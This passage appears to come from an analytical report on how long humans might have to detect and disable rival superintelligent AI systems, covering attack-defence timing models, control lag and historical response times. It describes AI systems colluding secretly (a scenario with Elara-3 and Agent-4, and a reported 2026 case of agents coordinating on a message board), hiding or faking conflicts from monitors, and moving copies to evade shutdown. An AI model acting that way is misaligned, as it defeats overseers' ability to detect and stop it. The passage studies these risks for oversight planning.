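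Thompson considers a series of worlds in which people have less and less power. In the first, people can punish a superintelligent system. In the second, the system is too strong to punish but has to compete with rivals for what people produce. In the third, it has no rivals. An opening between rival systems would be a chance to return from the second world to the first.

It is harder to find anyone arguing that institutions would speed up when they had to. The AI Futures Project's scenario simply assumes that the US government reacts more competently than it did in the group's earlier scenario. The government then merges AI companies, offers other countries a share of its computing power and negotiates a treaty, all in under two months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the project, thought this was "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but added that similar things often happened in exercises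 the group runs. Those exercises are only weak support, because players can agree to a treaty in an afternoon.

### How long openings would last

There is very little evidence on this, and none of it is a measurement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer the clearest way to think about it. Their model has an attack time, which the first powerful system needs to prepare an attack on its rival, and a defence time, which the rival needs to protect itself. It also has a lag, which is how far the rival's development is behind. The rival survives only if:

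attack time > lag + defence time

In one of their examples, the attack takes 30 units of time on average, the lag is 15 and the defence takes 3. The rival is usually safe after 18 units, so the attack comes too late and both systems survive. A stalemate of any length could follow. In another, the attack takes 6 and the lag is 60. The first system is ready to attack 54 units before the rival can do anything, and people never see a contest between them.

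Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein invented these values to show how the model works, but they argue provisionally that attack is likely to be quicker than the lag, and also quicker than defence, at least when neither side has invested much. Either condition is enough for a single system to win. They therefore have some reason to expect only one system to survive, though they think people would be safer if several did. Their model leaves out any human attempt to detect and disable the systems, which is what people would use an opening to do.

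The scenario by the AI Futures Project gives dates, though its writer chose them for a story. Elara-3 and Agent-4 are on opposite sides from late October 2027 until the AI systems settle their differences in December, which gives people more than a month to act. Governments act several times in that period, but the White House learns of the proposed settlement only in December, when Elara-3 reports its talks with Agent-4 and Deep-2, so even a faster cabinet could not have responded to the offer before then.

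The only real case that comes close is the July 2026 break-in, where agents running on two OpenAI models used a message board to settle conflicts between their plans. This is some evidence that AI agents can settle differences without people noticing, but it is weak evidence about rivals, because one company built both models and the agents gained from working together.

These sources are compatible with openings that last hours, months or years. In the timing model, the chance of success rises from 3 per cent for a one-day opening to 80 per cent for a thirty-day opening, so uncertainty about how long openings last matters more than most of the differences between institutions in the table.

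### When AI systems change faster than officials respond

Sienicki and Sienicki compare the typical interval between important changes to AI systems with the time people need to assess a change and respond adequately. They call it control lag when the interval is shorter than the response:

time between changes < time to respond

Suppose AI systems change every 30 days and officials need 45 days to write and test an emergency plan. By the time each plan is ready, developers will have replaced the version it was written for. The plan may fail if it relies on recognising how one model behaves, but a plan to cut the power to a data centre will work just as well on the new version.

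Sienicki and Sienicki also argue, more generally, that the mismatch does not prove that safeguards fail or that AI capabilities are pulling further ahead of people's ability to control them. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, and a developer can hold back a new version until the response is ready. The size and kind of changes matter as well as their frequency. They add that control can be inadequate even if the gap stays constant, and that it can be adequate for some time while the gap widens.

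Rosenbacke and colleagues do not estimate either interval, but they want AI companies to publish similar figures for how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes anyone to check it. Outsiders could then at least see whether the mismatch exists at a particular company. They would still have to find out whether the unchecked changes were dangerous.

### Whether past response times apply

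Past response times may overstate how long governments need, because leaders tended to use the time they thought they had, as the decisions on Korea and Cuba suggest. If officials knew an opening would last a day, they might well decide in two hours rather than three days.

The same times may understate how long governments would need, because a conflict between AI systems would be unfamiliar. In most of the historical cases, people knew what kind of event to look for. Military officers had seen invasions before, and central bankers had seen panics. The cases in which people looked for the wrong thing better show the effects of unfamiliarity. Congolese laboratory staff got 20 negative results from a test that could not detect the virus, and Israeli officers prepared for a raid by a few dozen fighters.

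The two corrections need not cancel out when both are put into the timing model. The table again uses invented figures and keeps implementation at three days.

| Assumption | Openings average 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition 1 day, decision 3 days | 3% | 43% | 80% |
| Decision cut to 2 hours | 12% | 61% | 88% |
| Recognition lengthened to 10 days | 0.6% | 20% | 62% |
| Both changes | 2% | 28% | 68% |

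With both changes, the chance is lower than in the original example for all three lengths of opening. Urgency mainly shortens the decision, and leaders can't hurry a decision about something they haven't noticed. Authorising an action in advance, as exchanges do with circuit breakers, has almost the same effect as cutting the decision to two hours, and it doesn't shorten the time leaders take to notice the opening either.

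The ten-day figure is a guess, and recognition could be faster than in the past. OpenAI's monitoring flagged a problem far sooner in September 2026 than it had in July. But that monitoring covered the company's own systems, and it would be harder to tell whether two rival systems were in conflict if they were trying to hide a conflict or fake one.

Implementation times probably apply best where the work is physical. Technicians who disconnect a data centre do much the same job whether the cause is a fire or a hostile AI system. The times apply less well if the AI system can move its copies elsewhere in the meantime, because that adds to the work while people are doing it. The slow deployment of peacekeepers is a poor comparison in either case, since turning off computers at home doesn't require sending troops overseas. The time spent agreeing on terms is more relevant, and in Gaza that took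 most of the year after the Security Council's vote.
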